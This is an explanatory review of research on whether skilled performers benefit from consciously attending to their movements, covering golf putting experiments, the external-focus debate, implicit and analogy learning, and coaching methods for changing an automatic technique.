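Christensen and colleagues proposed their own theory, Mesh, in *Cognition in Skilled Action* (2016). It holds that thought and automatic processes work together in almost all skilled action. Thought mostly handles strategy and adjusts the action to the circumstances, while the details of the movement are largely automatic. For example, an experienced driver going down an icy hill in a borrowed car might decide to stay in second gear and let the clutch up more gently than usual. She does not work out when each foot should move, but her decision changes how she carries out the practised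 movement.

Christensen and colleagues believe that experts can still give some thought to their movements. In their theory, an expert's attention can move very quickly between strategy and fine details, and thinking need not be slow, deliberate reflection. If the clutch began to slip, for example, a driver could attend to her left foot for a moment and then return to watching the road.

The evidence that experts use attention to adapt is mostly indirect. *Cognitive control, intentions, and problem solving in skill learning* (2022) describes a field study in which a learner mountain biker had to adapt to major changes in technique and equipment. The rider solved fairly complex problems while riding. According to the study, the adjustments were too large for automatic mechanisms, and too fast and complex for thinking as psychologists usually understand it. But learners are expected to think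 about a skill, so the study is weaker evidence about experts. A better test would have expert golfers putt across unfamiliar slopes, with and without a distraction. If the distraction harmed these putts but not short, flat ones, the experts must have been using attention to adapt.

Montero doubts the first premise for a different reason. Like Ericsson, she thinks automaticity halts improvement, and she reserves the word "expert" for people who got beyond it through analytical, effortful practice. This definition makes the claim that experts think easier to defend, because it excludes people who perform automatically. Her argument also concerns practice more than performance, since a player could analyse her swing all week and still play best in a match by not thinking about it.

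### The things researchers ask experts to watch

Christensen and colleagues accept that experiments show fairly convincingly that attending to a movement can impair it, but they doubt that every way of attending does so. In the batting and soccer experiments, the researchers told players what to monitor, such as the direction of the bat. Montero points out that experts may not normally attend to such things, and their performance may suffer because the focus is unfamiliar.

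Christensen and colleagues compare this to driving. A good driver spreads her attention over her position in the lane, her speed and the cars nearby. If a researcher told her to look for red cars and identify their make, she would probably drive worse, because the instruction would upset a finely tuned pattern of attention. That would not show that good drivers ignore other cars, since noticing them is part of driving well.

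Montero's main counterexample is a 2010 study by Suss and Ward, who asked expert shooters to monitor their trigger finger. The shooters did as well as when they focused on something unrelated to shooting. This suggests that experts can attend to a body part without special harm, perhaps because shooters already care about how they squeeze the trigger. But both conditions gave the shooters an extra task, so their scores could have matched even if both tasks made them slightly worse than usual.

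She also cites a small study by Nicholls and colleagues (2006), in which elite athletes kept diaries of stressful moments in competition. They commonly responded by increasing their effort and attention, and rated this as more effective than other methods, though these ratings are only their opinions.

In a direct test, each expert would name the technical point she normally thinks about while performing. She would then perform while thinking about that point, while monitoring something the researcher chose, and with no instructions. If Montero is right, her performance should suffer only when she monitors what the researcher chose.

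### Golfers who corrected their stroke while putting

In *The effects of conscious processing on golf putting proficiency and kinematics* (2011), Toner and Moran tested a more intrusive kind of thinking, in which golfers deliberately changed their stroke as they made it. Fourteen expert golfers, with an average handicap of 2.6, took 20 ordinary putts from 2.5 metres and 20 while correcting a flaw in their technique that the researchers had chosen. Half changed the direction the putter was travelling when it hit the ball, and half changed how steeply it was rising. Ultrasound recordings of the putter's position, taken more than 200 times a second, showed that every golfer had made the change.

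Each putt scored five points if it went in, three if it hit the edge of the hole, two if it went past and one if it stopped short, so the highest possible total was 100. The system also scored how consistent each golfer's timing and speed were, using European Tour players as a standard.

In a second experiment, 18 expert golfers putted in three conditions: normally, while correcting a flaw, and while monitoring where on the putter face they had struck the ball, which they reported after every putt. The table gives the averages from both experiments, with times in milliseconds.

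| Measure | Exp. 1: normal | Exp. 1: correcting | Exp. 2: normal | Exp. 2: correcting | Exp. 2: monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putting score | 87.6 | 83.6 | 89.1 | 83.0 | 80.7 |
| Consistency score | 75.9 | 66.6 | 74.7 | 68.6 | 75.5 |
| Backswing time | 641 | 665 | 650 | 665 | 659 |
| Forward swing time | 858 | 930 | 877 | 908 | 873 |
| Start of forward swing to impact | 326 | 338 | 299 | 312 | 302 |

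In the first experiment, correcting a flaw made the stroke significantly slower and less consistent, but the putting score did not fall significantly. This supports the second premise and counts against the third, since conscious control disturbed the movement without clearly worsening the result. Toner and Moran suggest that the golfers compensated for a change in one part of the stroke with a change in another.

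The second experiment produced the reverse pattern for monitoring. The golfers' strokes were as consistent as usual, but their scores fell significantly. Correcting a flaw again made the stroke less consistent without a significant fall in the score, although this time the differences in timing were not significant. (The paper prints a p value of 0.49 for the fall in consistency, which it calls significant, so the figure is probably a misprint.)

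Correcting their strokes may have made the golfers putt worse. Their average score was four points lower in the first experiment and six points lower in the second, equivalent to missing one to three more putts in 20. Neither drop was statistically significant, but with so few golfers, the experiments could easily have failed to detect a real loss of that size. Toner and Moran conclude that monitoring does more harm than correcting, but the scores for monitoring (80.7) and correcting (83.0) did not differ significantly either.

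The corrections may also have hidden some of the harm from thinking about technique. They were meant to fix real flaws, so a better stroke might have offset that harm. Toner and Moran recommend comparing the corrections with changes that neither help nor hurt.

Collins and colleagues (2001) found a similar pattern among elite weightlifters in competition. Under pressure, the lifters consciously changed their technique, and some moved less consistently as a result, but they still completed their lifts. A lift either succeeds or fails, so it may tolerate more variation than a putt.

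### What defenders of automaticity can reply

Much of this is compatible with automatic movement. Beilock and Gray wrote in 2007 that strategy, problem solving and decision making in sport rely on working memory, and that a skill can combine these with automatic control of movement. They could therefore agree that the driver on the icy hill has to think about which gear to use. They disagree with Christensen and colleagues about whether experts also benefit from thinking about a movement while making it.

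Experts often have little time for such thinking. Toner and Moran's golfers took just under a second to swing the putter back and strike the ball. A golfer who notices a problem halfway through can hardly reason about it before impact. Some of these golfers reported thoughts such as "smooth back," but a golfer could choose that thought beforehand and then make the stroke automatically. Gucciardi and Dimmock (2008) proposed that a general cue of this kind might trigger the automatic movement and keep the performer from controlling its parts. If so, experts can think about technique in broad terms without disrupting the routine, and the original argument's conclusion should cover only thoughts about separate steps.

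Experts may also perform well in spite of their thoughts about technique. Toner and Moran's golfers reported one or two such thoughts on average when putting normally, but this does not show that the thoughts helped. Toner and Moran consider the harm from monitoring more consistent with Beilock's predictions than with Ericsson's.

The soccer experiment is the best answer to the complaint about unfamiliar tasks. The same unfamiliar task slowed experienced players only when they used their right foot, so unfamiliarity alone cannot explain the effect. Christensen and colleagues could respond that players have no finely tuned pattern of attention for the weaker foot, so the instruction has nothing to disrupt. This would explain the result, but they would be conceding that practice makes a skill more vulnerable to at least some kinds of attention.

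Even if attention to technique harms performance, an expert may have reason to attend to it. A golfer cannot deliberately correct a faulty stroke without thinking about it at some stage. In *On the importance of critical thinking*, Toner and Moran (2016) defend their view that elite athletes must alternate between attending to their bodies and attending to the effects of their movements to keep improving. They were replying to Wulf, who believes that athletes should attend to the effects.

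### Attending to the body or to the effect

Wulf's research compares two ways of attending to a movement. With an internal focus, people attend to their own bodies, as when a golfer thinks about her wrists. With an external focus, they attend to the movement's intended effect, such as the motion of the club or the path of the ball. In the first experiments, published by Wulf and colleagues in 1998, people learned to use a ski simulator better when they focused on its wheels than on their feet. People learning to balance on a platform likewise did better when they focused on markers attached to it.

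Wulf's explanation is that an internal focus, unlike an external one, leads people to interfere with automatic control. This suggests a more moderate version of the coaches' advice, in which experts may think about what they are doing but not about their bodies. In *An external focus of attention is a condition sine qua non* (2016), she writes that studies of many tasks have consistently found benefits from an external focus, and that objections based on what performers prefer or are used to lack convincing evidence.

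Wulf's case for an external focus looked strong in 2021, when she, Chua and other colleagues combined the published experiments in *Superiority of External Attentional Focus for Motor Performance and Learning* (Chua, 2021). One set of data came from 73 studies with 1,824 participants and another from 40 studies with 1,274. An external focus was better on every measure, and the researchers concluded that selective publication could not have produced the advantage.

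McKay, Corson and colleagues, in *Reporting Bias, Not External Focus* (2024), reanalysed the same data and reached a very different conclusion. They were concerned that journals may be more likely to publish experiments that favour an external focus. Chua and colleagues had checked for this by averaging only the results that did not significantly favour an external focus, and had still found an advantage. But that check fails if journals don't treat all such results alike, for example by publishing near misses more often than clear failures, or results favouring an internal focus least often.

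Nobody knows exactly how researchers and journals selected the results, so McKay and colleagues fitted 36 statistical models and gave more weight to those that matched the data better. Some assumed that an external focus has an effect and others that it has none. Some assumed no selection, and the rest represented eight kinds of it. Six of these made the chance of publication depend on a result's statistical significance and direction. The other two used the fact that small studies need large effects to reach significance, and assumed that:

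expected published result = μ + *b* × SE, or μ + *b* × SE²

Here SE is a study's standard error, which is larger in small studies, and *b* measures how strongly the results rise with SE. The term μ is the result expected from a study so large that its standard error is almost zero.

The next table compares the published and corrected advantages of an external focus, in standard deviations. An advantage of 0.5 means people with an external focus did better by half a standard deviation on average. The last column shows how much the true effect appears to vary between studies, also as a standard deviation.

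| Measure | Published | Corrected (95% credible interval) | Spread among studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate performance | 0.26 | 0.01 (0 to 0.17) | 0.40 |
| Later test of the same task | 0.58 | 0.15 (−0.17 to 0.74) | 0.65 |
| Test of a changed task | 0.58 | 0.09 (−0.21 to 0.62) | 0.56 |
| Muscle activity | 0.83 | 0.06 (−0.35 to 0.69) | 0.49 |
| Distant effect compared with a near one | 0.22 | −0.01 (−0.38 to 0.30) | 0.42 |

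The data favoured no average effect on immediate performance over some effect by a factor of more than five. The evidence about learning was much less decisive, because the factor for later tests of the same task was only 1.3 and the credible interval still included a large benefit.

For a coach, the spread of the effects may matter more than their average. If the true effects on immediate performance follow a bell curve around 0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.40, about 95% of them lie between −0.8 and 0.8. An external focus would then considerably help performance in some situations and harm it as much in others. McKay and colleagues could not identify what distinguishes these situations, and they warn that differences in method might have produced some of the spread.

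They also acknowledge that their correction may have been too strong. They did not check whether participants followed the instructions about where to focus, and their data covered only studies published in English up to April 2019. They conclude that nobody yet knows whether an external focus provides a meaningful benefit.

No direct reply to the reanalysis seems to have been published, but a later result is consistent with it. According to *Further Evidence for an External Focus of Attention in Running*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, Murphy and colleagues (2025) failed to replicate a study of runners that had favoured an external focus. A single failed replication is not conclusive, especially if the effect varies between situations.

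The reanalysis weakens Wulf's general advice to athletes and her claim that the benefits of an external focus are consistent. It also weakens the finding that beginners learn less well when they attend to their own movements, and Toner and Moran's suggestion that an external focus explains why their golfers scored best when putting normally.

It does not directly affect the experiments in which Beilock, Gray, and Toner and Moran disrupted experts by having them monitor their performance. Those experiments compared monitoring with normal performance or with listening to sounds, and most did not involve an internal focus. The end of a golf swing, the direction of a bat and the point where a putter strikes the ball are all external by Wulf's definition, yet attending to them made experts perform worse. Only the soccer players attended to a part of the body. An external focus therefore does not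 always prevent disruption, whatever its average benefit. But these experiments were also small, and selective publication may have exaggerated their results too.

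## Learning a movement without learning rules about it

Reinvestment theory holds that players choke because they fall back on stated rules. If so, a coach could protect beginners years in advance by teaching them in a way that leaves them few such rules.

In implicit motor learning, people learn a movement while gaining little knowledge that they could put into rules. Explicit learning involves following stated rules or working them out for oneself. The difference is one of degree. According to *Is Implicit Motor Learning Preserved after Stroke?*, people learning to balance on a board will probably always know something about how they do it. But if largely implicit learning is possible, beginners need not start with the stage Fitts described, in which they rehearse instructions in words.

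### Putting while calling out letters

Masters (1992), in *Implicit knowledge, stress and skill failure*, tested the idea on 40 people who were new to putting. They took 100 putts a day up a slope from 1.5 metres away, practising for four days and taking a test on the fifth.

Two of the five groups had to say a random letter each time a metronome clicked while they practised putting. It clicked every 1.5 seconds at first and later every second. They had to keep the letters random even if their putting suffered. This task occupies working memory, so it should leave little room for noticing a fault in the stroke, thinking of a remedy and trying it out. A third group read detailed instructions from coaching books before each practice session. The last two groups had no instructions or letters and just tried to improve.

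On the fifth day, nobody called out letters or reread the instructions, and three of the groups putted under pressure. People in these groups had expected to earn £12, but now read that they could earn between £1 and £15, depending on how an expert judged their putting. A man in a golf pullover, who had supposedly played in the British Open, went behind a one-way mirror, and they occasionally heard coughing. The coughs were a recording, nobody judged the putting, and everyone received £12. The threat seems to have worked, since heart rates in these groups rose by three or four beats a minute and people reported more anxiety.

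The table shows what each group of eight did and how the number of putts they holed changed from the fourth day to the fifth.

| Practice | Test | Change in putts holed |
|---|---|---|
| Called out letters | Pressure | Rose |
| Called out letters | No pressure | Rose |
| Read instructions | Pressure | Fell slightly |
| Neither | Pressure | Fell slightly |
| Neither | No pressure | Rose |

After the last putt, everyone wrote down what they thought mattered in hitting a perfect putt. Masters counted technical statements, such as pointing the left index finger down the shaft, and ignored remarks such as "I did it by feel." The group with instructions listed the most rules. The participants who had called out letters listed significantly fewer than those who had been free to work out their own rules.

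The results followed the pattern that reinvestment theory predicts, but the evidence is weaker than that pattern suggests. Neither of the two falls in performance was statistically significant, and Masters describes them as trends. The two groups that got worse did differ significantly from the three that improved. But two of those three were under no pressure, so this comparison does not show that calling out letters protected anyone.

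A better test compares people who practised the same way. Among those who had neither called out letters nor received instructions, the group under pressure got worse while the other kept improving. Among those who had called out letters, both groups improved by about the same amount. Masters's idea requires this result, but with eight people in each group, a modest loss from pressure could easily go unnoticed.

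### Whether dropping the letters explained the improvement

The people who had called out letters also had an easier task on the fifth day, because they could now concentrate on putting. In a second experiment, Masters tested whether rest or extra mental capacity for putting explains why people improve when the extra task stops. He concluded that it was the extra capacity. So some of the improvement in his first experiment probably had nothing to do with how many rules people knew.

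Hardy, Mullen and Jones repeated the experiment in 1996 with an extra group that kept calling out letters during the test. Mullen (2000), in *State anxiety, conscious processing and motor performance*, reports that they expected this group to suffer under pressure as the explicit learners did, but it kept improving. It also became more worried than the other groups, with its average rising from 18.6 to 23.1 on a scale from 9 to 36, so staying calm does not explain its improvement.

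The explicit learners did not improve on the fifth day, but they had not improved significantly since the second day either, so they may have stopped improving for reasons other than pressure. Mullen doubts that they had reached their limit, because they holed only 39% of their putts while Masters's unpressured group approached 60%, though that group was different people in a different laboratory. Neither experiment included an explicit group that putted without pressure, which would have shown whether pressure was responsible.

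Mullen raises another possibility. Calling out letters during 400 putts may have gotten people used to having distracting words in their heads, so that worry would bother them less, whatever they knew about putting.

Bright and Freedman (1998) came to the opposite conclusion from Hardy and colleagues. According to Oldham's *Factors affecting the conscious control of movement* (2001), Bright and Freedman's participants improved in the test if they stopped calling out letters, but not if they continued. In a second experiment, Bright and Freedman had one group call out letters faster than another. The faster group putted worse during practice, but better than the slower group once both stopped calling out letters. This suggested that participants improved because they no longer had a second task to do while putting.

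Oldham suspected that the studies got different results because their participants had practised different amounts. Bright and Freedman's participants had taken only 160 practice putts, all in one day, compared with 400 over four days in the other experiments. Those calling out letters were holing only about 12% of their putts, so they could improve a great deal once they stopped. The explicit learners were probably still using their rules to putt and had no automatic stroke for the rules to disrupt.

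Oldham therefore tested the same people twice, after 160 putts and again after about 500. The first attempt failed because the competition for a team prize, meant to create pressure, did not make people anxious. Even so, people who dropped the letters did not improve significantly more than those who did not, as they should have if dropping the letters were enough to improve putting.

For the second attempt, Oldham offered cash prizes to 36 people and had two experimenters sit and score them, one of them in full view with a blank face. This time people did become anxious. After 160 putts, the groups changed by similar amounts, so Bright and Freedman's result did not recur. After 500, the two groups still calling out letters improved significantly in the test, while the explicit learners did not. The group that had stopped calling out letters also improved, though the significance of this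 result became borderline after a statistical correction.

Bright and Freedman's explanation cannot account for the people who improved under pressure while still calling out letters, in both Hardy's experiment and Oldham's. But these people were usually behind the explicit learners when the test began, so they may have had more left to learn. Oldham's experiment, too, had no explicit group that putted without pressure. The experiments make it plausible that learning without rules protects people, but two of them cannot compare explicit learners with and without pressure, and the first bases that comparison on very few people.

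### Starting close to the hole

Even if calling out letters protects people, it is a poor way to teach. *Implicit motor learning in children with autism spectrum disorder* notes that such tasks are fairly difficult and can confuse learners. They also seem to slow learning. Oldham describes an experiment by Maxwell, Masters and Eves (2000) in which people took about 3,000 putts, some while counting tones and others with no extra task. Those with no extra task putted better throughout practice.

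Errorless learning limits the rules a learner forms by reducing the errors that prompt them. A golfer who misses to the right is likely to decide that the putter was at an angle and try to correct it. If the correction works, she has learned a rule about the movement. A beginner who starts very close to the hole seldom misses, so she has few errors to explain. The coach then moves her back gradually to keep errors as few as possible at each distance.

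The surroundings can sometimes prevent an error. In Oldham's example, beginners learning a cartwheel often put down the wrong hand first. If they start from the end of a bench, they can keep their balance only by using the correct hand, so nobody has to tell them which one to use. But Oldham's main point is that people who learn without advice may settle on a method that works at first and holds them back later. A missed putt shows them that something went wrong, but not what. If the coach withholds all rules, the task itself has to lead the learner to a good technique.

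### Teaching a stroke with one image

Analogy learning replaces a list of rules with one comparison or image. *The Effects of Implicit and Explicit Motor Learning in Gait Rehabilitation* gives two examples. To put backspin on a basketball, players imagine placing cookies in a jar on a high shelf. To lift and place their feet properly, people relearning to walk after a stroke imagine crossing a frozen lake. Each image should bring about several adjustments at once, so the person doesn't have to remember them separately.

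Masters had already used an analogy to teach a topspin forehand in tennis, which he illustrates in his thesis. In 2001, Liao and Masters tested the method in table tennis using the image of a right-angled triangle. The bat has to rise as it moves forward to produce topspin, and the triangle's sloping side shows this path. They compared people taught with the image, people who learned the stroke while doing a second task, and people given explicit instructions.

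The review *Does implicit motor learning lead to greater automatization of motor skills* (Kal, Prosée and colleagues, 2018) includes this experiment. Learning from a single image had much the same effect as learning with an exhausting second task. Both the analogy group and the second-task group stated fewer rules than the explicit group, and both lost less of their performance when everyone had to play while counting backwards.

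An analogy only helps someone who understands the comparison. The image of walking on a frozen lake means little to a person who has never seen ice on the ground, and a translated image may lose the association that made it useful. A coach with pupils from several countries might need several images for one stroke. Another table-tennis analogy has the bat travel up the side of a mountain, which describes a similar rising path without any geometry.

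An analogy that people understand may still be a bad guide to the movement, and learning fewer rules doesn't help if the rules contained something the learner needed. In one balancing experiment in Kal and colleagues' review, people taught by analogy stated fewer rules than people given explicit instructions, but they balanced worse, both with and without a second task. They still balanced worse when tested again more than a day later.

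### What 39 comparisons show

Kal and colleagues reviewed 25 trials, with 1,040 participants, to find out whether implicit learning makes movements more automatic. They looked at how well people performed with a second task after training had ended. They also calculated how much the second task cost them:

cost = (score alone − score with second task) ÷ score alone × 100

Someone who makes 20 successful shots when only shooting and 15 while counting backwards makes 25% fewer with the added task. This drop should be smaller for a more automatic movement.

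The trials contained 39 comparisons between implicit and explicit learning. In 15, the implicit group did significantly better on at least one of the two measures. In two, both from the balancing experiment, the explicit group did better. The other 22 showed no clear difference. Kal and colleagues count only nine in favour of implicit learning, which matches the number of comparisons in which the implicit group also stated fewer rules.

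Eight of the comparisons concern an external focus of attention, which Kal and colleagues classify as implicit. This is debatable, because someone can think about the path of the ball and still collect rules about it. Five of these eight comparisons measured rules, and only one found a difference. Excluding all eight leaves 31 comparisons, of which 11 favour implicit learning and two favour explicit learning.

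Implicit learning may make movements more automatic in some conditions, but it does not do so reliably. Groups averaged only about 14 people, so many trials could have missed a real difference. The trials also reported too little about their methods for Kal and colleagues to judge how biased the trials were, so they did not combine the results into a single average. They found no sign of selective publication, but only 19 of the 39 comparisons reported the figures needed to check for it.

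Their review also does not settle whether implicit learning prevents choking. A person who can play while counting backwards has attention to spare, but may still start correcting her stroke when a championship depends on it.

The review does allow a check on the theory, which holds that implicit learners do better because they know fewer rules. If so, the two results should usually occur together. They often don't:

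- **Analogy learning:** The implicit group stated fewer rules in all 12 comparisons that measured them. It did better with a second task in five of these, worse in two and about the same in five.
- **Errorless learning, tested within a day:** The implicit group did better with a second task in four of 13 comparisons. It had stated fewer rules in only one of those four. In two there was no difference in rules, and the other did not measure them.

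The first putting experiment by Maxwell and colleagues (2001) is one of the errorless comparisons that found no difference in rules, yet the errorless learners putted clearly better while doing a second task. Perhaps people who seldom miss learn a more consistent stroke, however many rules they know. Or they may have learned fewer rules, and counting them was too crude to show it.

### What a count of rules measures

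Researchers usually count rules as Masters did, by asking people after training to write down what matters in the movement. The next table shows the average number of rules after the final test in Hardy's experiment and in Oldham's second experiment, which used the same kind of question.

| Group | Hardy and colleagues | Oldham |
|---|---|---|
| Read instructions | 5.63 | 10.44 |
| Called out letters in practice only | 2.75 | 6.11 |
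| Called out letters in practice and under pressure | 4.88 | 8.22 |
| Same, but without the first pressure test | – | 6.56 |
| Neither letters nor instructions | 6.37 | – |

Oldham's implicit learners wrote down more rules than Hardy's explicit learners. According to figures Oldham cites, implicit learners averaged about one rule in Masters's experiment and 3.5 in Bright and Freedman's. Maxwell, Masters and Eves take the higher figure as a sign that some of Bright and Freedman's participants had putted before. Oldham suggests that the researchers may have asked or scored the question differently. Either way, a count is useful for comparing groups within an experiment, but it can't show that someone learned without rules, and people who can list six or eight rules still have many they could reinvest.

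The order of the groups is also odd. In both experiments, people who called out letters until the end listed more rules than those who stopped for the last 100 putts, although they had less opportunity to think about their stroke. In Hardy's experiment, people who had never seen the instructions also listed more rules than those who read them four times. Groups this small can differ by chance, and these results give little reason to treat a difference of one or two rules as meaningful.

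A list of rules also doesn't show whether the person used them. Someone who has read coaching instructions on four days may remember the text but putt in some other way, like the driving instructor with her outdated rule. Someone who called out letters may have tried a correction and found that it worked, but forgotten it because calling out letters interfered with her memory. Her list would then be short because she remembered little of how she learned. The question may also not meet Shanks and St. John's standard of sensitivity, because people might recognise a rule they had left out.

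Counting a learner's rules is particularly difficult when she has been taught by analogy. She can state "Swing the bat up the triangle", which may count as one rule or none. But if she understands the image, she could work out from it that the bat should start low and finish high. The analogy may reduce the number of separate instructions in her mind without reducing what she knows about the stroke.

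Researchers could test the importance of rules more directly by giving them to people who have already learned the movement. They could train everyone with the same analogy, then have half of them memorise a list of rules just before a test under pressure. If stated rules make people choke, the half who memorised them should do worse than the others, but only under pressure. This would also address Mullen's objection about distraction, since everyone would have practised the same way.

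### From a few hundred putts to expert skill

Most of the people in these experiments were beginners. Participants had no experience of the task in 20 of the 25 trials that Kal and colleagues reviewed, and their experience was not described in the other five. Training lasted between one day and six weeks. After 400 putts, Masters's participants were holing 42%. He compares them to seven golfers with an average handicap of 6, who holed 78% from the same distance, although the slope in his experiment made the putt harder. He accepts that his participants' putting was not fully automatic.

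If implicit learning makes a movement more automatic than explicit learning does, the difference should be largest after short training. Kal and colleagues expect the two to converge, because explicit learners also stop needing their rules after enough practice. If most comparisons show no difference after a few days of training, there is little reason to expect one after ten years of practice.

For choking, the benefit of never having learned the rules might instead grow with practice, because an explicit learner who becomes an expert has both an automatic movement and the rules that can disrupt it. Oldham's results fit this prediction, since the groups differed under pressure after 500 putts but not after 160. But 500 putts is only a week's practice, and most of the people who took the second test had also taken the first, so the two tests differed in more than the amount of practice.

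It would be hard to keep a serious golfer from learning rules about technique over ten years, because she would read about putting, watch other players and wonder why she missed. None of the methods for learning without rules removes the rules that expert players already know, though a coach can give these players an image to think about instead of a list of rules.

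## Returning an automatic technique to conscious control in order to change it

People can learn a bad technique with or without rules, and it may be automatic before anyone notices it. Correcting it is a bigger task than the brief adjustments Toner and Moran asked golfers to make, because the new movement has to replace the old one permanently and eventually work without attention.

In *Refining and regaining skills in fixation/diversification stage performers*, Carson and Collins (2011) distinguish two versions of this task. Athletes refine a technique when they move to one that is new to them, as ski jumpers did when they began to hold their skis in a V. They regain a technique when they go back to an earlier one that worked better, for instance after an injury. Only an athlete who is regaining a technique could have an earlier description of it to recover.

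### Why the old movement comes back

Suppose an experienced driver has always let the clutch up too quickly. Deciding to change gear sets off her whole routine, including the fault, so to correct it she has to hold back the old movement as well as make the new one.

Proactive interference occurs when something learned earlier gets in the way of something new. Sperl and Cañal-Bruland study it by giving skilled typists a new rule that disrupts their usual way of typing. Sperl, Ruttloff and colleagues (2021) report in *Effects of motor restrictions on preparatory brain activity* that typists immediately slow down and make more mistakes, but some cope much better than others. Those who do badly on the stop-signal task, which tests how well people can cancel a response they are about to make, tend to suffer more interference. Sperl, Ambrus and colleagues note in *Electrophysiological correlates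 underlying interference control in motor tasks* that theories of skill change predict such a link.

These results concern how much a new rule disrupts typing at first. They don't show that the typists who initially struggle most take longest to master the new movement, or that practice at cancelling responses would help them.

Sperl and colleagues suggest that making the old response physically impossible may help, because the performer then doesn't have to suppress it. For example, a typist who must stop using one finger could have it taped down. But the old movement may return when the restriction is removed. Carson and Collins cite an experiment in which people who had pedalled to a metronome drifted back towards their natural rhythm once it stopped. This tendency is often useful. Carson, Collins and Richards (2016) point out in *Initiating technical refinements in high-level golfers*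 that a golfer who adjusts her swing for a ball on a slope needs her usual swing back on level ground.

Laboratory research by Kostrubiec and colleagues suggests that how people learn a new movement affects how long it lasts. People who gradually shifted an existing movement towards the new one were more accurate at first, but the new movement was less stable than when people learned a clearly distinct pattern. Carson and Collins conclude that athletes should start by making the old and new movements as distinct as possible, which means attending to both.

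Performance usually drops during the change, because the athlete has given up a practised movement before the new one is reliable. According to *Technique Change in Experienced Golfers*, a symposium abstract, many golfers find the return to conscious control very discouraging.

### A golfer's new downswing

Carson and Collins's Five-A model divides the change into five stages: analysis, awareness, adjustment, re-automation and assurance. In *Tracking technical refinement in elite performers* (Carson and Collins, 2015), they describe taking a 27-year-old professional golfer, whom they call Chris, through all five. He sometimes curved the ball too far to the left and had spent five years with several coaches trying to correct his downswing.

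During analysis, the athlete and coach work out what is wrong, whether technique is the cause, and whether the change is worth the disruption. Copying a champion is usually a mistake, because elite athletes' movements differ so much. The athlete also has to want the change. Chris discussed his earlier coaching and hit shots in a motion-capture suit, which recorded his existing swing.

In the awareness stage, the athlete pays conscious attention to the old and new movements, usually by alternating between them. Chris swung the old way and then the new way while a screen replayed video of both. He hit into a net so that he couldn't watch where the ball went.

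Adjustment means gradually dropping the old movement and returning to normal conditions. Chris moved from the net to the driving range and then the course. He also imagined the new swing and updated the image to match his best attempts so far.

Once Chris could produce the new swing consistently, he began re-automation, in which the athlete stops attending to the changed part. He used a cue that captured the rhythm of the whole swing. Another golfer's cue was "swish." In the next stage, assurance, the athlete tests the technique under stress until both athlete and coach are convinced that they can leave it alone. Chris did this by hitting difficult shots after riding an exercise bike on the range and after sprinting on the course.

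### Tracking attention without asking about it

After every ten shots, Chris rated his mental effort on a scale that runs to 150. His ratings rose from as low as 5 to 138 in the awareness stage, then fell to as low as 10 in the assurance stage. But the ratings depend on what golfers notice and choose to report, so Carson and Collins also measured how much each part of the swing varied from shot to shot. They expect a part to vary less when the golfer controls it consciously, while other parts vary more. Once the golfer stops attending to that part, the variation should return to its earlier pattern.

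This prediction comes from a 2014 experiment with professional golfers, which Carson and colleagues summarise. Each golfer hit ten shots with their usual curve and ten with the opposite curve. For the opposite curve, they concentrated on one bodily feeling that would produce the change. The part of the swing they attended to varied less than usual, and other parts varied more. But the opposite curve was also a less familiar shot, which could by itself have made the rest of the swing less consistent.

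For Chris, the part to change was the front-to-back distance between his left hand and right elbow halfway through the downswing. The comparison part was the sideways position of his left elbow relative to his breastbone. The table gives the average distance and the variability of both parts relative to the analysis stage, which is set at 1. Most figures are calculated from ratios in the paper, which gives too little detail to fill two cells.

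| Stage | Hand distance (cm) | Variability of hand | Variability of elbow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis | 31.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Awareness | 32.7 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Adjustment | 45.7 | 0.6 | 2.7 |
| Re-automation | 37.5 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Assurance | – | – | 1.3 |
| Follow-up | 40.9 | 1.4 | 1.3 |

The hand lost some of its new distance during re-automation but stayed well away from its old position, even 77 days after the programme ended. Its variability fell during adjustment and then recovered, as expected. But when Chris first concentrated on the hand, its variability rose, contrary to the prediction. He may have been trying out different positions, since the distance in this stage ranged over about 30 centimetres from session to session.

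The elbow result is weaker evidence than it seems because Carson and Collins could identify a suitable body part for comparison only in retrospect, after several sessions. A motion-capture suit records so many positions that some will probably show the expected rise and fall by chance.

Another result makes it less clear what variability measures. In the 2016 paper by Carson and colleagues, three golfers varied less in the part of their technique they were trying to change when they hit into a net than when they hit onto a driving range. Yet they reported little or no difference in mental effort. The net may have helped them concentrate without trying harder. Or variability may partly depend on something else, such as whether golfers have a distant target to adjust for.

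### Two golfers who did less well

Carson and Collins also describe two less successful attempts. John, a 42-year-old professional, moved his elbow to the intended position during the backswing. His mental effort fell too, but not steadily. Once the elbow was right, he noticed other parts of his swing that seemed wrong and began to focus on them. Nobody checked later whether the change had lasted.

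Concentrating hard on technique is not enough to change it, as the case of Peter, a 25-year-old amateur, shows. He was not convinced he needed the change and kept switching between different parts of his swing. His average mental effort rose sevenfold and stayed high, but the movement shifted by only about five centimetres and then went back. With the competitive season approaching, he, his coach and the researchers agreed to stop.

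Carson and Collins attribute much of the difference to commitment and mental skills. They may be right, but a golfer whose swing isn't improving also has good reason to lose faith in the method. Chris's five years of failed attempts make it less likely that he would have improved anyway, though he may have needed only a different correction. The paper gives no tournament results for him, so it does not show that the new swing held up in competition or lowered his scores.

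### Contrasting the old way with the new

The practice of alternating two versions of a movement is older than the Five-A model. According to *Four Steps for Movement Correction in Sports*, Lyndon developed a method called old way/new way in 1989 for use in education, and sports institutes in Australia and Finland later adopted it. In 2002, Hanin and colleagues published case studies of two Olympic athletes who used it.

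Carson and Collins describe a later case in which Hanin and colleagues (2004) corrected an Olympic swimmer's starting dive in a single 90-minute session. The swimmer first became aware of how the faulty dive felt, then of how the correct one felt, and then alternated the two, calling each dive "old way" or "new way." Finally, the swimmer practised the new dive with variations, such as gliding different distances, while getting tired. Three days later, at the national championships, 85% of the starts were correct, and eight months later 94% were. But the researchers judged a start correct only by whether it was faster, so these figures do not show directly that the technique had changed.

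Collins, Morriss and Trower (1999), in *Getting it back*, used a similar contrast to help an Olympic javelin thrower regain a technique lost after an injury. Carson and Collins describe two drills, both with a three-step run-up. In one, the athlete threw with the left hand as well as the right, which made the movement feel unfamiliar and forced the athlete to concentrate. In the other, the athlete deliberately threw with the current, faulty position and then with the old, correct one. The athlete gradually dropped the left-handed and faulty throws.

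The thrower also listened to a tape of short bleeps that marked when each foot should land and whose pitch indicated effort or the phase of the throw. Later, the thrower practised throwing between sprints and in simulated competition. The recovered technique lasted at least two years, and the thrower again reached distances last achieved four years before the programme.

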